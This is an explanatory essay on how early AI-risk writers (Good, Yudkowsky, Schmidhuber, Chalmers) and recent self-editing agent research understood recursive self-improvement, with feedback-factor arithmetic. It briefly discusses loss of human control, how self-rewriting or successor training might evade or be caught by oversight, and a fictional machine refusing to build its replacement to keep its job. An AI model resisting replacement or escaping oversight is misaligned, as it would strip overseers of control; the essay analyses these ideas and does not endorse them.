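# What "AI improving AI" meant in early writing on AI risk

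## Three things that "AI improving AI" can mean

Early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) warned that AI would begin to improve AI. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement, which he called an "intelligence explosion". By 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, had in mind a program that rewrites its own code. The general idea is usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that raises the capacity for further improvement. People now also use that name for AI tools that help human researchers, and two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, attribute "a lot of confusion" to the differing definitions. It is easy to get confused because a single discovery can count as AI improving AI in three separate ways.

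Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an AI agent that ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, a small open-source project for training a chatbot. About 20 of the changes it tried transferred, and the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of about 13 minutes. A saving like this could come about in three different ways.

In one of them, a program makes itself faster, without anyone building a new one. The program learns as it runs, using a procedure that is part of its own code. It finds a wasteful step in that procedure and replaces it, so the same learning takes about a tenth less time. Its next search for waste starts from this faster version.

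The program could instead use the faster method to train a separate, better model, which then takes over the search. The older program stays as capable as it was, and its operators may well switch it off.

Or a team of engineers might ask an AI assistant to find ways to make training runs cheaper. The assistant tries hundreds of changes overnight. In the morning the engineers read through the few that worked, throw out the ones they distrust and put the rest into their next model. Whether the assistant itself gets better depends on what the engineers do with that model.

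### Definitions

In *self-rewriting*, a running system changes the code or algorithms that produce its own thinking. In *successor design*, a system designs or trains a separate, more capable system. In *research contribution*, AI does part of the AI research while people set the direction and judge the results.

The words "more capable" in the definition of successor design exclude most cases of distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Engineers do this often, and in a loose sense the large model has produced a successor, but the small model is usually weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, notes that distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot directly advance the best models.

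The label "research contribution" sets no upper limit on how much of the labour AI does. An assistant could write nearly all the code and run every experiment, and the label would still fit as long as people choose the problems and decide what counts as a success. Human judgement can gradually shrink to formal approval, with no obvious point at which the label stops fitting.

| | Self-rewriting | Successor design | Research contribution |
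|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The running system's own code or algorithms | A separate, later system | Any part of AI research: code, data, experiments, chips |
| Who does the work? | The system itself | The older system | AI and people together |
| Who chooses the goal and judges the result? | The system, once it is running | The older system, unless people step in | People |
| Does the improved system do the next round? | Yes, at once | Yes, when the successor takes over | Only if people adopt the result and give it the work |

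*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts some 1,250 recent papers by questions close to two of these, the ones about what changes and who judges. The question about the next round determines whether the process is recursive. If the improved system never improves anything in turn, the process ends there, however large the first improvement was.

### Code, weights, training and scaffold

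Ordinary software consists of code, instructions that one programmer writes and another can read. Today's language models also run on code, but reading it tells you little about how they behave. They are neural networks, and their behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one node in the network acts on another. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) compares the weights to adjustable dials.

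Training sets the model's weights. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the mistake, and this repeats over an enormous number of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and broadest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the result at lower cost. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the weights usually stay the same once a developer puts the model to use.

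A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To get it to do a long task, engineers wrap it in a scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which is an ordinary program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The scaffold sends the model instructions, runs the code the model writes, returns the error messages and stops the loop when the task is done.

Changing a scaffold therefore means editing text. An engineer can read the edit, compare it with the old version and undo it, and it takes effect the next time the program runs. The agent can make the edit too, which is why Chen and colleagues regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Nobody can improve a model's judgement by picking out which of its billions of weights to alter. The practical way to change them is to train the model further, with a signal that rewards better answers,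 and then run tests to find out what the training did.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Hexo Labs, tests both kinds of change on one system. The task was to read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and pick the right charge out of 191. One language model, gpt-oss-120b, did the task, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs of each attempt and rewrote the scaffold. These edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, largely because Claude built a conventional text classifier and tuned its settings. When progress stalled, Claude switched to training gpt-oss-120b through a small add-on set of weights, and accuracy reached 70.1%, compared with 45.0% for the best earlier system.

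The extra 20 points fit the view that changing a model's weights can improve it in ways that editing its scaffold does not, but they are weaker evidence than they look. According to the paper, the trial programs ran against the test cases during training, so the same cases seem to have been used for both the reward and the final score. The main comparisons also do not include a run with weight changes alone. Although the title refers to "self improving AI", Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unchanged at the end of the experiment. The model that got better at law was a different one, which did none of the improving.

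The idea of a program that rewrites its own code is harder to apply to a language model. "Its own code" could mean the scaffold, which is easy to edit but produces only some of the thinking. It could mean the weights, which produce most of the thinking but which nobody knows how to edit by hand. Or it could mean the training code, which usually isn't running while the model is in use. If a model discovers a faster training method, the method has no effect until somebody starts a new training run, and that run produces a new set of weights. So the scenario in which a program speeds itself up barely applies to today's models, and tends to turn into successor design. Chen and colleagues also describe an exception, a growing line of work that updates weights during use.

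In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen explains the difficulty as a lack of understanding. An AI researcher might notice that its working memory is too small for good research, but if its own workings are a black box to it, noticing this does not tell it how to make the memory larger.

### The feedback factor

None of the three processes has to run away. Whether one does depends on its feedback factor, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes.

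Suppose that a first discovery brings a gain of 1, in whatever unit. With a factor of 0.5, that gain causes a further gain of 0.5, which causes 0.25, which causes 0.125. The total creeps up towards 2 and never passes it. For any factor *f* below 1, the sum is

1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *f*)

so a factor of 0.9 gives 10 and a factor of 0.99 gives 100. At exactly 1, every round adds another full unit. At 1.1 the gains themselves grow: 1, then 1.1, then 1.21. They add up to about 16 after ten rounds and about 1,160 after fifty, and the sum has no limit.

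Feedback alone is therefore weak evidence that the process will sustain itself. A factor of 0.5 doubles the value of every discovery, but the process still dies out. Small errors in estimating the factor matter a great deal near 1, because 0.9 and 1.1 would be hard to tell apart in the first few rounds, even though the process eventually dies out at 0.9 and keeps growing at 1.1.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more careful measure related to this number: the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic progress rises when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, with people and computing power held constant. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls, but progress does not hit a ceiling as it does in the simple sum. Part of the effect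 is direct, from old ideas to new ones. The rest comes through AI, as better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. The strength of that loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop: links with strengths of 2 and 0.3 give a loop with a strength of 0.6.

Their numerical estimates are, as they stress, very rough. They measure capability by score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. For the period since coding agents appeared, they get about 9% per point, based on a fourfold productivity gain that engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported over 16 points of progress (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is very likely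 too high. They also think the return per point has been rising, so a value below the threshold now is only weak evidence that it will stay there.

A factor above 1 may also later drop to 1 or below. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level routine that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency. AI can double its speed, but no further gain is possible. If AI helps mainly with work like this, the result is a spurt of progress that then slows.

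The factor also leaves out time. Fifty rounds at 1.1 take about two days if a round lasts an hour, and half a century if it lasts a year. The length of a round depends heavily on the process. A program that edits its own running code might finish one almost at once, whereas a successor trained the way models are now needs weeks or months of pre-training. Research contribution moves at the pace of the people who check the results. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that there would be delays even without those people, because digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for them to finish.

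### Why a warning has to name its process

Someone who warns that AI will soon improve AI is asking others to watch for it and be ready to act. Where they should look depends on which process the person means.

Self-rewriting would show up in a running system as changes to its own files that nobody ordered. Sensible precautions would include limits on what the system can write to, a record of every version and a way to restore an old one. These precautions would not catch successor design, which can leave the designing system unchanged. On current methods, successor design would show up as a large training run, with the chips and money it requires. Intervention is useful before the run starts, or before the new model is put to work.

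Research contribution is the hardest to see from outside, because it looks like a company's ordinary work. The evidence is in internal records, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know particularly little about AI systems that companies use only in-house. The proposed response is mostly disclosure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, among other things, the share of technical advances that AI produces and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models.

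The dangers differ as well. Lermen argues that a system that understands itself well enough to rewrite itself probably also understands how its preferences are encoded, so it has a better chance of preserving them. A system that trains a successor it does not understand faces the same alignment problem that people face now, which is how to give a new AI the goals its developer intends, and the goals could drift a little further with each generation. Lermen expects humans to lose control by default in both cases, but still insists on the distinction because the speed differs, and speed determines how long anyone has to react.

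The three labels are applied in hindsight. Early writers did not share them, though some drew distinctions of their own. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists the terms in order of publication from 1965 on, and most were used only by the writer who coined them. Older descriptions do not always fit one label. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early AI that could design "an improved version of itself", which he called recursive self-improvement. His wording could mean either self-rewriting or successor design.

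## A program that rewrites its own code

### Seed AI

In papers from the early 2000s, Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an AI that would do most of its own development. Programmers would write a first version that could read its own code, understand what each part was for and replace the parts it could improve on. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit these papers with defining recursive self-improvement.

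People can't rewrite their own brains. Someone with a poor memory for names can learn a trick for remembering them, but can't redesign the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps store memories. Yudkowsky pictured a mind as a stack of layers, with code at the bottom and deliberation at the top. Humans can effectively work on only the top layers, while a program whose code is stored in a file can in principle change all of them.

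A system must be able to do AI research to improve itself, but a system that can do AI research is already what the programmers were trying to build. Yudkowsky answered that people would do the early work. In 2008 he compared a new AI to a baby and said it would stall almost at once if it had to improve itself. Its programmers would improve it until its own changes were big enough to lead to further changes. In his account, self-rewriting takes over only after a period of ordinary research, and he gave no way to measure when that happens.

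### The levels argument of 2008

Yudkowsky set out the mechanism in a blog essay called "Recursive Self-Improvement", published on 1 December 2008 as part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the debate as a book. Yudkowsky expected that some AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours, which he called "FOOM". In the essay, he tried to explain why self-rewriting would differ from all earlier progress.

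It begins with the long chain of work behind any solved problem. An engineer who designs a bridge uses knowledge of gravity. Scientists found that knowledge with the methods of science, people invented those methods with their brains, and natural selection produced the brains. Yudkowsky sorts the chain into five levels:

- **Metacognitive:** the process that builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers, at least to begin with.
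- **Cognitive:** the mind's own machinery, which does an enormous amount of work out of sight. You know what you are seeing, but not how your visual cortex does it.
- **Metaknowledge:** knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method.
- **Knowledge:** how gravity works, for example.
- **Object level:** the problem at hand, such as the bridge.

Suppose you ask a capable AI to write a chess program. It uses what it knows about chess and programming, and it thinks with algorithms that its programmers gave it. Writing the chess program doesn't change the AI itself.

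Now suppose you give the AI another programming job, which is to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory runs on X. When it finds an improvement, which Yudkowsky calls X+1, it can install X+1 in its own code and start on the next problem with a better memory. The object level, meaning the problem the AI is working on, is now the same as the metacognitive level, meaning the process that shapes the AI's mind. For humans these levels are far apart, because working on a problem such as building a bridge doesn't redesign the brain.

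One reader asked what "better" means here, since a memory can be faster, larger or more accurate, and these can conflict. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, because it would have beliefs about which other tasks relied on it and why. He conceded that an AI without this insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that its programmers would probably do most of the development. The argument therefore depends on an AI that can understand its own parts as well as edit them.

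Others told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself, since farming fed more inventors, who invented better farming. He thought this blurred two different things, because farming and science did not change the brain's circuitry, and he wanted a term narrow enough to exclude them. Hanson answered that you can describe almost any new thing either as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, and that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new channels for growth. The narrow usage did not last, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term "very inclusively", even to cases where humans still do nearly all the work.

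### Does it have to flatline or explode?

Yudkowsky expressed the difference that recursion makes by replacing one equation,

y = f(t)

with another,

dy/dt = f(y)

In the first, progress *y* depends only on elapsed time *t*, while in the second, the speed of progress depends on the progress already made. His example is a bond. If you spend the interest, you will have collected $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so y = m·t. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, the equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, and its solution is the exponential curve of compound interest.

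He then claimed that a process that feeds back into itself like this "should either flatline or blow up". He argued that anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and compared achieving that to flying through a very narrow keyhole.

The equation alone doesn't support this. What happens depends on *f*, and plenty of choices lead to neither outcome. Here are four, each starting from y = 1:

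| Speed of progress, f(y) | Solution | Value at t = 10 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − y | 2 − e^(−t) | almost exactly 2 | Flatlines |
| √y | (1 + t/2)² | 36 | Keeps growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| y | e^t | about 22,000 | Grows at a constant percentage rate |
| y² | 1/(1 − t) | none | Reaches infinity at t = 1 |

The second row is the awkward one for Yudkowsky. If the speed of progress is *y* raised to some power, every power between 0 and 1 gives growth that never stops and never runs away. This wide range is the same one that Cunningham and colleagues describe when their measure of feedback is below 1. Growth at a constant percentage rate does require the power to be exactly 1, so part of Yudkowsky's intuition holds.

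Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he was talking about progress at a pace people would recognise. Smooth exponential growth that doubled every hour would look like an explosion, and growth that doubled every ten thousand years would look flat, so perhaps only a narrow range of speeds would count as gradual. But then the claim depends on the constants in the equation, which the equation does not supply. Yudkowsky himself said he did not think you could really solve equations like these to describe a self-improving AI.

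His other support is historical. Natural selection pushed on brains with roughly constant force, and the results did not slow down. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and a human brain is only about three times too large for a primate of our size. Then roughly constant brains produced science and technology, which grew exponentially or faster. Feed an exponential into the second equation and you get dy/dt = e^y, which starting from zero reaches infinity at t = 1. (Infinity here means that the equation no longer describes anything real.)

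I think the weak step is the substitution itself.

A record of progress over time, f(t), reflects both how hard the improvements were and how many people and resources went into finding them, and the number of people rose enormously. The second equation instead requires the rate at which a system of ability *y* can improve itself. The two functions need not have the same shape. Yudkowsky partly recognized this in a postscript, where he took back some of what he had written about knowledge growing exponentially and noted that resources grow that way because people reinvest them. He also allowed that deliberate redesign of a mind might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, though he thought it unlikely.

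Hanson had a different reason for doubt. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities, which work well because of many details that depend on one another. Nobody expects the sudden discovery of a theory of cities to make one city vastly better than the rest, and he expected minds to improve gradually too. A reply under Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* makes the narrower point that it is an open question which AIs would add this kind of recursion at all.

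### Two programs that stopped

Yudkowsky knew that self-rewriting programs already existed and had not exploded. He discussed two of them.

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a chip can run. An optimising compiler also looks for ways to make those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, you can run it on its own code and get a faster compiler. Yudkowsky supposed a speed gain of about 50%. But the new compiler follows the same rules as the old one, so when you run it on its own code again, it produces the same result, only sooner. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

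The compiler meets most of the definition of self-rewriting because it changes its own code, and the improved version can start another round immediately. But it doesn't get better at finding improvements, so its feedback factor is zero after the first step.

EURISKO got further. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wrote it in the early 1980s and described it in a 1983 paper. It used heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next, and could apply them to other heuristics as well as to ordinary problems. According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, it reportedly became world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. In Yudkowsky's account, it improved some of the rules it used to improve rules, and the new ones worked noticeably better and made a few further changes to themselves before the process stalled.

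Yudkowsky's explanation is that both programs were far weaker than the humans who wrote them, and that each had a small stock of possible improvements to use up. Other explanations would fit the facts too. A commenter on his essay *Recursion Magic* complained that he ignored Lenat's theory of why EURISKO slowed down, which Lenat gave as his reason for moving on to Cyc. Cyc is a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers can use, so Lenat presumably thought EURISKO lacked knowledge. The two explanations suggest different remedies, and one stalled program is not enough evidence to tell which is right.

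EURISKO was one of many disappointments. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that belief in such a system had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". This record is evidence against the idea that self-editing is sufficient. It is weaker evidence about stronger systems, because Yudkowsky's theory also predicts that weak ones will stall.

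### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, a program designed so that it would never make a bad change to its own code. It acts in the world like any other program, but part of it searches for mathematical proofs about the machine itself. To allow this, the designers give it a formal description of its code and hardware, of what it knows about its surroundings, and of its utility, a number measuring how well it achieves its goal.

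The machine searches for a proof that switching to a particular piece of new code now would bring more expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the switch. The proof searcher is part of the code too, so the machine can replace it in the same way. It doesn't need a second program to improve the searcher, or a third to improve the second. Yudkowsky agreed that this was real recursion of the sort he meant, but thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to believe.

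The hard part is proving that a change is safe. This is easy enough for some changes. A compiler can replace a slow set of instructions with a faster one that gives the same answers, and a proof only has to show that the answers match. But a change that makes a program cleverer gives different answers. Whether they are better depends on the problems the program will meet, and nobody has a complete formal description of those problems.

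Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool may help in one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. In their experiments, two agents each tried to make file editing more precise. Li, Li and Li (2026) note in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that one version solved 23.3% of the test tasks and the other 40.5%, a gap that came from how each agent coded the same idea.

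There is also a limit in principle. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that improvement is undecidable in general, which means no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. It may still be possible to prove that a particular change is one. A Gödel machine could therefore run without making a mistake and still find almost no changes it was allowed to make. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible implementation as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems built since then no longer require proof.

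### Agents that edit their scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, a scaffold around a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The program then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent goes through the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
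3. The new agent takes a coding test.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is worse.

Keeping weaker agents lets the search return to ideas that prove useful later. The score fell at two steps in the best agent's lineage.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace exact strings of text, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

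To measure how much of this gain came from recursion, Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, so that better agents never became better editors. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, according to the figures that Li and colleagues collect, so 19 of the 30 points came from ordinary search and recursion seems to have added the other 11. On the smaller set of Polyglot tasks used for this comparison, the full system gained 24 points and the version without recursion gained 14. The benefit of recursion looks real but modest, and neither result shows progress speeding up.

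The program also had a fixed core, written by people, that kept the archive, picked parents, and turned test results into instructions for the next change. The procedure for producing those instructions was designed for coding, and it helped that the test and the self-editing were both coding tasks. If an agent got better at writing poetry, there would be no reason to expect it to get better at editing itself.

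Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction. Their system, DGM-Hyperagents, puts the part that does the task and the part that makes the improvements into one program, and the program can edit both. It is about as close as engineers have come to the merging of levels in Yudkowsky's memory example, though much remains fixed:

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents |
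|---|---|---|
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Partly fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing which agents to build on | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests that score the agents | Fixed | Fixed |

The newer system can edit more and handle a wider range of tasks, but it is no better at coding. Its score on the full Polyglot set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which its designers call comparable to the earlier result. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0% to 71%, while the older system, the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine, stayed at 0%. When people adapted the older system to the task by hand, it reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71% in statistical terms.

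The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early gain was just learning to use the right one.

A better test of recursion is whether the system became better at improving things in general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze the part that makes improvements, and had it produce graders for Olympiad mathematics. The original agent made no progress in a typical run of 50 attempts. The experienced agents made substantial progress, and nearly all the benefit came from the improving part, which had added a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked, among other things. This is decent evidence that a program can improve its ability to improve, though the researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

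In both systems, each agent edits a copy and leaves the original in the archive, so a strict reader could call the copy a successor. Other systems come closer to changing a program as it runs. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces pieces of its own code in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its tools while it works on a software problem. But these too mostly change the scaffold and leave the model unchanged.

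On Yudkowsky's levels, most of these edits look like metaknowledge. Checklists, second attempts and notes on what worked are procedures for thinking well, and people have improved those for centuries without redesigning their brains. A language-model agent's cognitive level lies mainly in its weights. By Yudkowsky's standard, today's self-editing agents are therefore doing something closer to inventing the scientific method than to rewriting a brain. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can install a new procedure and follow it every time, which people rarely manage.

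The frozen model also limits how far the edits can go. The best scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.5% when the experimenters switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the original scaffold, the newer model scored only 19%, so the gains from a better scaffold and a better model add to each other. But a company trained the newer model, and the agent had no part in that training.

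### Why reading the weights is not enough

An agent could open a file containing its own weights, since developers publish the weights of some models and coding agents can easily read files. A model with 120 billion weights that could take in a million numbers at a time would have to read the file in 120,000 parts. The bigger problem is that reading the numbers wouldn't show the agent how it works.

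A programmer who writes a memory system usually puts it in a recognisable part of the code, with names and comments that describe its purpose. Training does not label a network's weights this way, and one weight may play a small part in recalling dates, matching verbs to subjects and many other tasks. Someone reading the file of weights could see that one of them is 0.013, but not what would happen if it were changed to 0.014. The model could run experiments to find out, but so could anyone else with the file. Being the network gives it no obvious advantage, just as having a brain does not tell a person how the brain works.

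This is why the request for a better version of memory algorithm X is so hard to carry out on a neural network. Some of the network's memory runs on ordinary code, such as the rules for looking back over earlier text, and an AI could read those rules and write better ones. But the weights were trained with the old rules and would probably work badly with new ones until someone retrained the model. The rest of "algorithm X" is spread through the weights, so it can't be taken out as a separate part. Yudkowsky's AI could work on itself because it knew what each part was for, but the networks that now do most of an AI's thinking have never come with that knowledge.

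Some systems do change their own weights while in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that update anything from a small set of added weights to the entire model as new data arrives. Researchers usually choose an objective beforehand, such as making the model's predictions more confident or more consistent with each other, and an algorithm works out the adjustments. The model still doesn't understand its weights or examine them to decide what is wrong.

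Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat this lack as the main obstacle to sustained self-improvement. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself. A program can therefore simulate its own code and test changes to it without paradox. After reviewing experiments on language models, they conclude that current ones show only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have complete access to the workings that produce their answers.

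When a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make them worse. This helps explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a benchmark that people chose.

They propose that self-improvement has a threshold, like the one John von Neumann suggested for machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below a certain complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while above it the products could become more and more complex. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present the threshold as a hypothesis, and say that the theorem alone does not show that current models fall below it. Access to a complete description of a network may also be the smaller part of the problem, because someone could use that description to work out what the network will compute and still not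 know which change would improve it.

A system can still improve without understanding itself. Natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding, and the Darwin Gödel Machine found useful edits largely by trying them. Understanding would make improvement faster, because a system that understands why a change will work can skip most of the trials. Yudkowsky's forecast of weeks or hours relied on that advantage. Trying a change to a scaffold means running a set of tests, and 80 such trials took two weeks. A serious trial of a change to a large model's weights can mean training a new model.

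## A machine that designs its successor

An AI that has to train a new model to improve is building a successor. Good described this when he wrote about an intelligence explosion. His machines are very good at engineering, and they use that skill to design the next machine.

### Good's argument

Good (1959) describes an early version in the last two paragraphs of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a simple learning machine made of artificial neurons. At the end, Good supposes that someone has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People can then have it design a better one. An "explosion" follows, machines take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody needs to work any more. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination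 of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

He expected little warning, because he guessed that a mechanical brain would be of no real use until it was close to some critical size. The world would then go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. So he wanted more work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

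In the same lecture, Good described a different idea that sounds much more like self-improvement. He defined learning as changing a procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II. A system that improves this method is doing type II learning, and the same pattern continues at higher levels. He used this idea to speculate about the layers of the brain's cortex, but didn't connect it to the explosion, which in his account comes from designing machines.

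The better-known version is a single paragraph in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
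5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps give you a machine that is better than any person at designing machines. The third step needs the added premise that people designed this machine. It can then design something better than itself, because it designs better machines than people do. The argument has a small gap, because Good compares the machine with individuals, and large machines are the work of teams. A machine that is better than any single engineer might still not beat a thousand engineers working together for ten years. Good's word "far" closes some of the gap, and running many copies of the machine would close more.

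The problem is in the fourth step, where Good went from one better machine to an unlimited series of them, and from what a machine could do to what would happen. He gave no argument for either inference.

In 1965, I. J. Good described a more capable machine than he had in 1959. The earlier machine only had to be good enough to design a better one, and it might have been bad at most other things. The later machine already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. This makes the argument easier to defend, but it does not cover a system that is excellent at some parts of AI research and poor at the rest.

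Good probably thought there was little difference between building a human-level machine and building an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

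Good's argument does not require a machine to read or edit its own code. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which people would teach with reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. He also wondered whether it would be wrong to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete, which assumes that its replacement would be a separate machine.

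Good allowed one exception. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He had made a similar suggestion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), about letting a selfish machine grow larger. This is a fallback for a machine that won't build its replacement, and it involves adding hardware rather than rewriting a program. Later summaries tend to miss this distinction. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed machines would one day be smart enough "to make themselves smarter", which fits the fallback better than his main argument.

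### A chain of designers

Academic philosophers mostly ignored Good's paragraph for the next few decades. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it as a formal argument, so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. ("Singularity" is his name for the intelligence explosion.)

David Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, and he considers this conservative.

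The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people made the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and the improved method yields more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Simulating a human brain neuron by neuron has the same problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since people can keep improving the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process. So the first AI probably won't be the best that its method can produce.

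The step from AI+ to AI++ requires a chain of successors. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system and AI₀ its creator, human or machine. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ. AI₁ then creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on until the chain reaches AI++.

For this to work, every system in the chain must be sufficiently better at designing than the one before. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The extendible method doesn't guarantee this, because a method can be easy to improve the first three times and very hard to improve the fourth.

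The outcome depends heavily on how much each system improves on its creator. Suppose AI++ means 100 times the starting level of intelligence, whatever the unit. If each system is twice as intelligent as its creator, the chain needs seven generations. If each is 10% more intelligent, it needs 49. Now suppose the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, which is Chalmers's pattern for diminishing returns. Every machine in this chain designs a better one, and the chain never ends, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

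Each machine can design a better one forever without causing an explosion. This happens in the shrinking chain, where a feedback factor of 0.5 makes each improvement half the size of the last. Good leaves out this possibility when he says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

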